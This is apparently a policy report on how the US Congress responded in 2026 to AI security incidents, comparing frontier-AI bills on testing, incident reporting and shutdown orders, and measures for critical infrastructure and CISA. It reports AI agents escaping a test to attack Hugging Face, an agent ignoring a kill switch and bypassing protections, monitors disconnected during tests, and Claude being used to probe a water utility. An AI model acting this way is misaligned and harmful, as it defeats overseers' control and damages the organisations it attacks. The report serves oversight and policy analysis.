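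In late July the two members turned this part of the draft into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is now a better guide than the draft to what they want, because it changes which developers must comply and how quickly they must report.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced another House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public, although the headline from Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, makes the bill look like a response to the attack.

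The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A September bill from Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would pause the development of "advanced" AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, Common Dreams reported. Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

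The ROOT CAUSE Act, by Morgan Luttrell and the New York Democrat Ritchie Torres, is much milder. It is one of four bills from House Homeland Security members in November and would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents. ExecutiveGov notes that the board could not regulate anyone and nobody would face liability based on its findings.

The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, which Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California published in November with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Johnson reports that it would require companies to publish and enforce safety frameworks and disclose how they use AI to do research and development autonomously.

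| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | Penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Developing AI models | The company writes its own framework and must enforce it | Civil penalties | Johnson |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | Daily fines | Biometric Update |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Developing frontier models, with revenue above $500 million a year | Auditors that CAISI certifies | Up to $1 million a day | Future of Privacy Forum; Cybersecurity Dive |
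| FRONTIER Act | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; larger developers have more duties | Licensed evaluators; Commerce Secretary for emergency orders | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for disobeying an order, and prison if wilful | U.S. House of Representatives |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Offering a model that used over $100 million of computing and earns at least $500 million a year | Homeland Security Secretary | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million a day for disobeying an order | U.S. House of Representatives |
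| Sanders–Casar bill | Developing "advanced" AI or superintelligence | Congress, by imposing the pause and the ban | 20 years in prison for superintelligence, as Sanders proposed | Common Dreams; Tom's Hardware |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | A major cyber incident | A majority of the investigations board | None | ExecutiveGov |

### Testing before release

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps. A developer above it would have to give the Energy Department code, training data and weights on request, and could not release the model without complying. The department would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". Some of these are easy to test for on practice networks like AISI's. But the definition Roll Call quotes also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets",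 and no laboratory experiment can measure the effect an unreleased model will have on the labour market.

As Biometric Update describes the testing programme, it would inform Congress and produce a plan for permanent oversight, but a developer that took part could apparently still release a model that did badly in the tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would test their own models and publish the results no later than the day of release. Withholding or knowingly misstating the results could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, but the government would have no right to test a model before release.

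At the House Oversight hearing of 2 December, Morgan Plummer, vice president of policy at the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, said Congress should require companies to test their most powerful models "for dangerous cyber capabilities before release" and report serious incidents to federal regulators. He also wanted independent evaluators to have enough access to check the safeguards and monitor how fast the laboratories are advancing.

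OpenAI had made a similar request in September, as Hawley opened his inquiry into the company. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". According to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), OpenAI wanted the regulation to include testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting.

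This list does not settle who could stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an earlier OpenAI blueprint that would require a CAISI evaluation but would not let CAISI block the release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead.

The main difficulty with compulsory testing is that a developer can simply wait for a deadline to pass, but without a deadline an understaffed agency could hold up every new model. The Institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to test their models. But it counts only about five frontier laboratories, and CAISI and its British counterpart assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI released the weights. Testing a few companies' models for hacking ability therefore looks feasible, but testing them for everything on the Energy Department's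 list does not.

Congress would also have to decide which models to test. OpenAI wants the rules to depend on what a model can do, but the Energy Department bill and the FRONTIER Act use the amount of computing used to train it. Computing is easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as training grows more efficient, or if a company uses little computing to distil a strong model from somebody else's. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the Act to a dangerous model trained with less computing. Under the Energy Department bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The Kill Switch Act is more flexible because the Homeland Security Secretary would update its definitions every year.

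Any duty that begins at release leaves out models still in development or internal use. OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so such a duty might not yet have required the company to test it. Another Senate bill, from Sen. Warner's office (2026), has the same limitation because its testing section concerns models "prior to public release". Marius Hobbhahn's proposal to embed evaluators during development and internal use would cover these models, but would require many more evaluators and far more intrusion into companies' work.

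### Access for independent evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators a legal right of access to the biggest companies. A "large" developer, defined as one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years, would have to pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, which has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* notes that the yearly auditor would need only basic competence, not a licence.

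The licensed organisation would report at least every six months. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and refusing could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. The standard it would apply is loose, because a developer meets it if the expected benefits of its models outweigh the catastrophic risks. A company that expects its models to cure diseases could justify a lot of risk on that basis.

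These powers go well beyond what METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI. Under the Act, evaluators could ask about safeguards, which OpenAI had excluded from that review, and their report would have to describe any material limit on their access. The Act would also reduce METR's worry about losing future invitations, because it would legally require very large developers to give some evaluator access.

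The developer would still choose which licensed organisation to hire, so evaluators would have a reason to please it. They would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The sponsors rely on licensing to deal with this. The Commerce Department would check evaluators for ties to the industry and could revoke the licence of one that overlooked serious failings.

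A more basic problem is that few suitable evaluators exist. Plummer's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government should do the evaluations until a private market develops. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that, with so few developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent. The FRONTIER Act's timetable strengthens the case for government evaluation, because the duty to hire an evaluator would not begin until a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first one with room for a client, and would not begin at all if the department never licensed one.

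The SAFE AI Act outline is vaguer. It refers to channels for working with the government and outside researchers, which could mean much less than a right to see records.

### Reporting incidents

California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The discussion draft set similar deadlines, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Kill Switch Act keeps the 15-day deadline, while the FRONTIER Act shortens it to 72 hours.

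The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four require no harm. The developer first decides whether an incident has occurred, but the 72-hour reporting period begins once it has enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore could not delay by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion. Unlawfully failing to report could cost it up to $1 million a day.

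Companies might respond to reporting requirements by looking less carefully for incidents. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents, and others can use its reports against it, as California's attorney general has done with OpenAI's. The FRONTIER Act would keep reports confidential, but any state attorney general who opted in would receive them, and the Act doesn't stop that official from suing over their contents. But a company that doesn't report an incident also takes a risk, because the victim may discover the intrusion first, as Hugging Face did, and the penalty grows every day after the deadline.

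The ROOT CAUSE Act deals with this problem by separating investigation from blame. Its board would choose incidents by majority vote, determine their causes and recommend changes. Employees may speak more freely to investigators who cannot punish them. Companies could ignore the recommendations, but the board could still be useful alongside regulators and courts, which would keep their own powers. DHS had proposed something similar in *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), when it asked Congress to put an earlier review board into law.

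Two narrower bills deal only with reporting. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. A voluntary programme is better suited to flaws that outside researchers want to publicise than to incidents a company would rather keep quiet. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which is separate from his bill with Lieu, would make it mandatory to report high-risk incidents to the federal government, according to PYMNTS.

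A federal duty may also replace stronger state laws. The discussion draft would have stopped states from regulating model development for three years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this provision made it harmful overall.

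The FRONTIER Act would displace only state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but it sets no end date for this. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Californians would at least gain faster incident reporting, with a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days.

### The power to restrict or stop a model

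Even without these bills, the government used export controls to block Anthropic's models in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported. Two of the proposals would create a procedure specifically for stopping models.

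The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut a model down, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The Homeland Security Secretary could order any of these steps after a serious incident, but would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. An incident counts as serious if the model does something nobody intended that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It also counts, even without damage, if the model resists a shutdown, hides an ability from monitoring or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

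The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act before any harm occurred, but only if there were an imminent risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met that threshold. Wilfully disobeying an order could lead to ten years in prison.

An administration could misuse such a power against a company it dislikes. The Anthropic case raises this worry because the Pentagon had fallen out with the company months before the Commerce Department acted, although that does not show that the dispute caused the suspension. Supporters can answer that the government has already found a way to stop models, and that a statute would add limits. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs written reasons and lapses after 90 days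 unless the Secretary makes a new finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order. But until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose a product for weeks before a judge considered the case.

The limits in the Kill Switch Act are weaker. Its orders have no expiry date. A company has 48 hours to request reconsideration, and the order stays in force during that time. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

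Anthropic has proposed its own draft bill, which Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. Requiring a judge's approval gives companies more protection against abuse but takes time. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk before the department went to court, about as long as the main attack on Hugging Face lasted. In a post quoted by CNA, Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

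Congress would have to reconcile the FRONTIER and Kill Switch Acts before passing both. The FRONTIER Act would be the only basis on which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A Kill Switch order based on such a risk could therefore be unenforceable. An administration could still use export controls if it gave a different reason.

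The Sanders–Casar bill would halt development without waiting for an incident or an official's finding. Casar argued that the technology is "less regulated than the average food truck". The worry about China that senators raised at the September hearing applies most strongly to a pause. The bill's supporters could reply that the agents known to have broken into other organisations in 2026 came from American companies, so a pause would reduce that danger at its current source. That is a fair reply about accidents, but a pause would not protect against hackers who use foreign models.

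### Case one: a hosted model

The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act both cover hosted models from large American developers, and Anthropic's suspension shows that a company can carry out a shutdown order. The Energy Department's tests would apply before a model's release. But switching a model off does not undo what its agents have done, and officials can order a shutdown only if they know there is a problem. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents about a week after the break-in ended, so a shutdown order could not have prevented it.

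The switch may also fail. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch and bypassed several other protections before somebody stopped it manually. This is a good argument for the Kill Switch Act's requirement that companies maintain the ability to shut models down. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement. However, the Kill Switch Act does not expressly require companies to test the switch, and an untested switch may not work in an emergency.

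### Case two: a downloaded open-weight model

None of the bills can recall a model from private computers. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that run a model and offer it through a hosted or similar service, so it does not cover a developer that only publishes weights. Lieu said that "advanced closed-weight models" made the bill urgent (Rep. Lieu's office, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The Homeland Security Secretary could widen the definitions, but no developer can shut down copies on other people's computers, so requiring that ability would in effect ban publishing weights. The Act could still reach a large cloud company that hosts someone else's open model.

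The FRONTIER Act is more useful before a model's weights are published than after. Releasing the weights of an existing model counts as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish a new risk assessment no later than the release. In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could forbid the release. The order would also cover altered versions of the model, including abliterated ones, and later models trained largely on its answers. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, so anyone else who already had a copy could keep using it.

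The Energy Department could likewise test an open model only before its release, and the Sanders–Casar bill could prevent only new models. The ROOT CAUSE board could investigate an attack after it happened. These measures would do little about members' main worry after the April session, because models that run on laptops, like NCITE's, probably took far less computing power to train than the thresholds require.

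### Case three: an incident in internal testing

The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could argue that the test ended once the agents left it, because under the Act red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment. But the Act does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the test was still under way. It is also unclear whether the Act covers an unreleased model. A company comes under the Act because of models it offers to others, but its duties may then extend to all its models above the cost threshold.

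Some exclusion is justified because developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour in tests without reporting every result. The FRONTIER Act has a more precise exemption, which covers only deception in evaluations designed to elicit it. The Act has no such exemption for loss of control and expressly covers internal use, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack.

The deadline for OpenAI's report is less clear, because the Act does not define "loss of control". If the term includes an agent reaching the internet without permission, the report could have been due at the end of May, about six weeks before the attack. If the 72 hours began when the security team opened an incident on 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack. If they began only when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, the report would have been due by 23 July, two days after the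 company told the public. Congress could remove much of this doubt by listing unauthorised internet access as a reportable event.

The ROOT CAUSE board could have investigated the attack afterwards. The Energy Department's tests come too late for a model still in development. The SAFE AI Act outline, as Johnson describes it, would reveal companies' research practices but does not clearly require them to report individual incidents.

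Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act requires a developer to warn organisations attacked by its agents. A duty to warn victims immediately would be a simple addition to either bill. It would spare them the delay that Hugging Face experienced and help them more directly than a confidential report to the government.

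## Defending federal networks and critical infrastructure

Most of the bills on testing and shutdown would regulate the companies that develop AI models. Members have also heard a case for leaving the models unregulated and strengthening the networks that attackers target. A repaired flaw or a strong password works against any intruder, including a criminal with an abliterated model, a foreign intelligence service or an agent that has escaped from a test. This approach is difficult because there are so many targets. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, while the country has about 170,000 public water and wastewater systems, a figure Virginia Wright (2026) of the Idaho National Laboratory gave a House Science subcommittee in May.

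### Critical infrastructure and operational technology

Critical infrastructure means the sectors that are vital to the country's economy and security. CNA gives banking, energy and emergency services as examples, and the federal government counts 16 such sectors. Many of them depend on operational technology, the computers and equipment that control machinery such as pumps, valves and turbines.

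An intruder who controls operational technology can cause physical damage, whereas a break-in to an office network mostly puts information at risk. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that targeted the control systems of an Iranian uranium plant. IT Brew's *Experts urge action on OT as key partnerships face expiration* (2025) notes that the worm disrupted the plant's equipment more than the computers it infected.

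In June 2026, Andrew Garbarino spoke about intruders who might turn off a gas pipeline or change the amount of chlorine in drinking water. In remarks that the House Homeland Security Committee published, he said that water and power systems were "never supposed to be digital" and that some of their flaws may be impossible to fix. Using AI to find flaws is less useful to owners who cannot repair them.

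### The attempt on a water utility in Monterrey

Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at the industrial security company Dragos, testified at the Senate's September hearing on rogue AI. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, but not necessarily inventing new ways to attack them, Liu reported. His example was a January 2026 intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico.

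Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an unknown attacker who broke into several Mexican government organisations. Another security company, Gambit, recovered a large collection of the attacker's material. Dragos examined more than 350 items connected with the utility, most of them malicious programs that AI had written. The attacker used Claude for planning and most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the data collected.

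The attacker got into the utility's office network and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the plant's systems and identified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude then tried to guess the server's password with an automated attack, which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the plant network.

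The case supports both parts of Gaudette's claim. Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of programming to hours, and the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. Dragos based its comparison with human attackers on professional judgement, not measurement. The company says it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that public discussion has sometimes exaggerated the danger. Both statements are fairly persuasive because Dragos sells protection against such attacks and has little commercial reason to play down the danger.

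Gaudette told senators that the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Dragos reported only that the guesses failed. Gaudette's explanation is plausible, since Claude's list included the manufacturer's defaults. But the list also included guesses based on information about the utility, so changing the default to something obvious, such as the utility's name, might not have been enough.

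### Which ordinary measures still work

Speed is almost no help to an attacker against a good password. There are about 3 × 10²¹ possible passwords of 12 random letters and digits, and a program that tried a million every second would need about 100 million years to try them all. The attacker would have to steal the password or find a way around it. A separation between the office network and the plant is similarly hard to defeat by speed alone. In Monterrey the two were linked through a server with a single password, so one lucky guess could have given the attacker access to that server.

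Patching, or installing a repair for a known flaw, is much more of a race, and defenders seemed to be losing it, judging by the Verizon figures that Michael Coates gave the House. According to his statement, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 20 per cent of the breaches in the same survey. Faster patching would have left most of the other routes open, including stolen passwords.

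Dragos, which sells monitoring for plant networks, argues that prevention alone will become less effective as models improve and that operators also need such monitoring. In Monterrey, however, prevention stopped the attacker at the edge of the plant. The case better supports monitoring the office network, which the attacker had already badly compromised. An alert there might have ended the intrusion before Claude found the server.

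### Small utilities

Changing a default password costs almost nothing, but somebody has to know that the device exists and has a default password. Gaudette said that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff, money and visibility to monitor their networks effectively. Corman (2026) told the House Science hearing that water is among the least well funded of the 16 sectors. According to Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, only a quarter of water utilities assess their cyber risks every year (American Infrastructure, *Senator Warns of Cybersecurity Risk to U.S. Water Systems*).

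It is harder to say how much AI has added to the danger. Experts told a Senate committee in February 2026 that AI was making attacks on water systems more frequent and more sophisticated (Willson, 2026, *Water utilities brief Congress on uptick in AI-driven cyberattacks*). But the committee's chair, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, said better data were needed to track how often incidents happen and how serious they are. Without those data, the claim about frequency is hard to check.

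After summer attacks on water systems in several states, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would create a CISA pilot programme giving infrastructure operators free access to frontier models and technical help, with priority for small, rural, nonprofit and publicly owned organisations. According to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026), the bill would authorise $100 million for 2027 to 2031, but Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. A White House pilot in Texas has no significant budget and relies on companies volunteering their services.

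$100 million shared equally among 170,000 water systems would come to less than $600 each over the whole period, and operators in the other 15 sectors could apply too. The pilot could therefore help only a small minority of operators. It would also find flaws faster than a utility with one part-time technician could repair them, unless the technical help included people to do the work. Tisdale (2026) proposed to the House Science subcommittee that Congress fund "circuit riders", cyber advisers who travel between rural water systems. Circuit riders would be slower than software but would directly address the staff shortage.

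Utilities also cannot be sure how much federal help to expect. David Hinchman of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, said in May that the administration intended to leave more infrastructure protection to state and local governments. He said in E&E News' *AI-fueled cyberattacks threaten water sector, experts say* that the administration had not yet explained how.

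### Three bills on federal networks and CISA

On 18 November 2026, Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee introduced four bills, which Infosecurity Magazine lists in *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create an investigations board, and the other three bills concern federal networks and CISA.

Matt Van Epps's AI INSIGHT Act covers AI agents that run on federal civilian systems. Agencies would have to know which agents are on their networks, give each one only the access its job requires, monitor what it does and be able to stop it. CISA would provide guidance and technical and operational help. ExecutiveGov reported that Van Epps called every such agent "a new potential target for adversaries".

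Suppose an agency uses an AI agent to sort incoming benefit claims. The agent needs to read the claims but not change payments or write to outsiders, so the agency can withhold those permissions. If hidden instructions in a claim hijacked the agent, those limits would contain the damage, and a record of its actions would help staff find out what had happened. The agency could then switch it off without waiting for the developer or a court, even if the agent ran on an open-weight model, because the agency controls the machines and accounts.

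This is a sensible use of established security practice, and it does not depend on solving prompt injection. But it would apply only to federal civilian agencies, not to a water utility's agents or a developer's test environment, and an attacker's outside agent would not appear on any agency's list. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a different approach by Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican. Their China FIREWALL Act would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices, whereas the AI INSIGHT Act would control what an agent can do regardless of where its model came from.

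Vince Fong's BRIDGE AI Act would start a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from national laboratories, universities, research centres and private companies.

Andy Ogles's SECURE IT Act would make the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, legally responsible for coordinating security with the information technology industry. The department already has this role, so the bill would change little day to day, but it would make it harder for an administration to give the work to another department. Democrats were already objecting to a similar move. In June the Treasury was leading work on a new clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, later named Gold Eagle, and Bennie Thompson objected that this job belonged to CISA and that the Treasury lacked the expertise.

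### CISA's staff and its patching directive

Thompson (2026) states in *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson* that CISA has lost more than 1,000 staff since early 2025. MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats* put the reduction at roughly 1,000 in May 2026. Don Bacon, a Republican who chairs the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber, also criticized the administration, saying it had "weakened CISA".

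In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel said that CISA was sending out fewer alerts and that NIST now adds explanations to only some of the software flaws it lists. Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, attributed both changes to lower staffing and funding. Such alerts may be the main source of warning for a small utility without its own analysts.

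The BRIDGE AI Act would bring in scarce skills, but a pilot is unlikely to replace 1,000 people. Thompson and Troy Carter of Louisiana have proposed a CISA task force on AI security that would identify gaps in the workforce. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*, its members would come from CISA's existing offices, so it would not add staff. Funding more posts would require a spending bill. MeriTalk reported that in November, Senate appropriators recommended about $2.68 billion for CISA in 2027, along with staffing protections, and Democratic committee aide Moira Bergin said the incoming House majority would try to reverse cuts and speed up hiring.

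CISA can still give orders to other civilian agencies. In June 2026 it told them to rank flaws by risk and fix the most dangerous first, explaining that AI is shortening the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks on systems without it. The order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, followed an executive order that also called on CISA to create or expand programmes for AI-enabled defensive tools. Ranking by risk makes sense when agencies have more flaws than they can fix at once. But the directive does not bind private companies or local utilities, and CISA needs staff to help agencies that fall behind.

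### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is often called "CISA 2015", although it is separate from the agency. It encourages companies to share signs of an attack, such as the internet address it came from, and ways of stopping it. Sharing is voluntary. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the main protections:

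- Companies can share this information with one another without breaking competition law.
- They can monitor their own systems for security purposes without being liable for doing so.
- They do not lose trade secret protection or legal privilege by sharing information.
- The public cannot obtain the shared information through freedom of information requests.
- Federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes.

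These protections cover the sharing and monitoring, but not any carelessness that let an attacker in. This may be why President Trump's AI task force was, according to CNA, still discussing in November how to get infrastructure operators to report attacks without fearing legal consequences.

The law may not fully cover attacks on AI models either. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what is needed, but wants Congress to add distillation attacks explicitly. Adding them could ease the competition-law worries Chris Meserole described to the House in June.

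The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had a ten-year term that ended on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again briefly in early 2026. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* reports that Congress renewed it in February. Another stopgap funding bill then extended it into December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

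Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a longer renewal. He wants to add a provision barring the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of confusing the law with the agency, whose past work on online content had angered Paul. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Paul will lose the chair in January because Democrats also won the Senate.

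By 4 December 2026 the law had neither lapsed again nor received another extension. It was due to expire on 11 December, the same day as government funding. Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026) reported that Senate majority leader John Thune had begun the procedure for a funding package on 3 December. The package might include the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the House version would renew the law until 2035 and add definitions for AI. The main obstacle was a dispute over the war with Iran, which Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported was affecting both the funding bill and the defence bill.

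The practical harm from another short lapse is uncertain. Industry groups said that Gold Eagle would be at risk without the law's protections. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in information sharing under the temporary renewals, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from taking part. Congress could reduce that uncertainty by renewing the law unchanged for a few years, as he suggests, and working out the AI provisions in the meantime.

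### The hearing scheduled for 10 December 2026

Ogles's subcommittee has scheduled a public hearing on readiness for a major incident for 10 December, the day before the law is due to expire. The House Homeland Security Committee lists as witnesses Dragos chief executive Rob Lee, Stacy O'Mara of the company Armadin, Tatyana Bolton of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, and Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute.

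Two of the witnesses have already taken positions on these questions. Bolton has called for a long-term renewal of the 2015 law, arguing that shared reports let CISA and the FBI warn other potential victims. Lee said on a 2025 panel that he wanted a "focused CISA" that works with companies on threats but leaves technical support to the private sector because, he argued, government tools cost more and perform worse. His company sells such support. Kim Zetter, a journalist on the panel, thought such a narrow role would be a problem for small utilities.

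No one from CISA is on the witness list. In June, Thompson asked for hearings with officials from CISA and other agencies, saying that Congress could not oversee the government's work on AI security without hearing from the people doing it.

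## What Congress has done with the evidence

Members of Congress have responded to the evidence on AI security with letters, inquiries and about 20 bills. By 4 December 2026, none of the bills had become law, and no head of an AI company appears to have testified to Congress about the break-ins by AI agents.

### Letters, inquiries and invitations

A few weeks after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in November 2025, Senators Maggie Hassan (D-N.H.) and Joni Ernst (R-Iowa) wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they asked how his office and other agencies had responded and whether the White House knew of similar cases. They also asked whether the hackers had attacked targets in the United States, which the House hearing in December did not settle. If Cairncross replied, his answer does not seem to be public.

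Members of Congress sent more letters after the break-ins of 2026. On 10 August, 29 House members led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui asked OpenAI how it monitors agents during tests. They cited a report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. In a separate letter, 22 members asked Anthropic what safety measures it had introduced since its own agents' break-ins. That day Casar and other Democrats also asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, for a hearing with the heads of the leading AI companies. Gizmodo's *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath* notes that the Speaker cannot issue subpoenas himself. House Oversight held a hearing on the incidents almost four months later, with technology and cybersecurity experts as witnesses instead of company heads.

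Josh Hawley could ask for more because he chaired a subcommittee. In a letter of 9 September, he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records on its handling of rogue agents. According to Reuters, he complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" of the Hugging Face attack. Richard Blumenthal wrote separately about agents that had used public websites to communicate. It is not publicly known how many of Hawley's questions OpenAI answered by the deadline. Hawley held his hearing the day before the deadline, so the senators could not count on having the answers when they questioned witnesses.

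Sam Altman declined to attend that hearing. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived the Friday before, giving him five days' notice, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Short notice is a reasonable excuse for missing one hearing, but the private meetings are a poor substitute because the public cannot check what OpenAI said in them.

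Two other senators, Maria Cantwell (a Washington Democrat) and Mike Rounds (a South Dakota Republican), wrote to Jay Clayton, chair of the president's AI task force, in October and again on 18 November. They first asked for a national strategy on AI safety and cyberdefence, and then for security standards for agents and faster work on defensive tools. In the second letter, they also mentioned a test by the Canadian company Cohere in which a Chinese Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China without permission. That example is more specific than anything said about Chinese coding tools at the June hearing, but Cohere sells competing models, and an attempted connection does not prove sabotage.

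### Where the bills stand

Only one of the bills, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, has passed either chamber. The House approved it, and the bill tracker congressdocket now lists it with the Senate Homeland Security Committee. In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

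Most of the other bills have not advanced since being referred to a committee. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on Energy Department testing, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is one of the oldest and has been with the Senate Commerce Committee for 14 months. The Kill Switch Act is still with House Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

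Two bills are called the AI Cyber Defense Act. Josh Gottheimer's bill would help infrastructure operators use frontier models. The other, described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, would have NIST and industry define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for stopping them.

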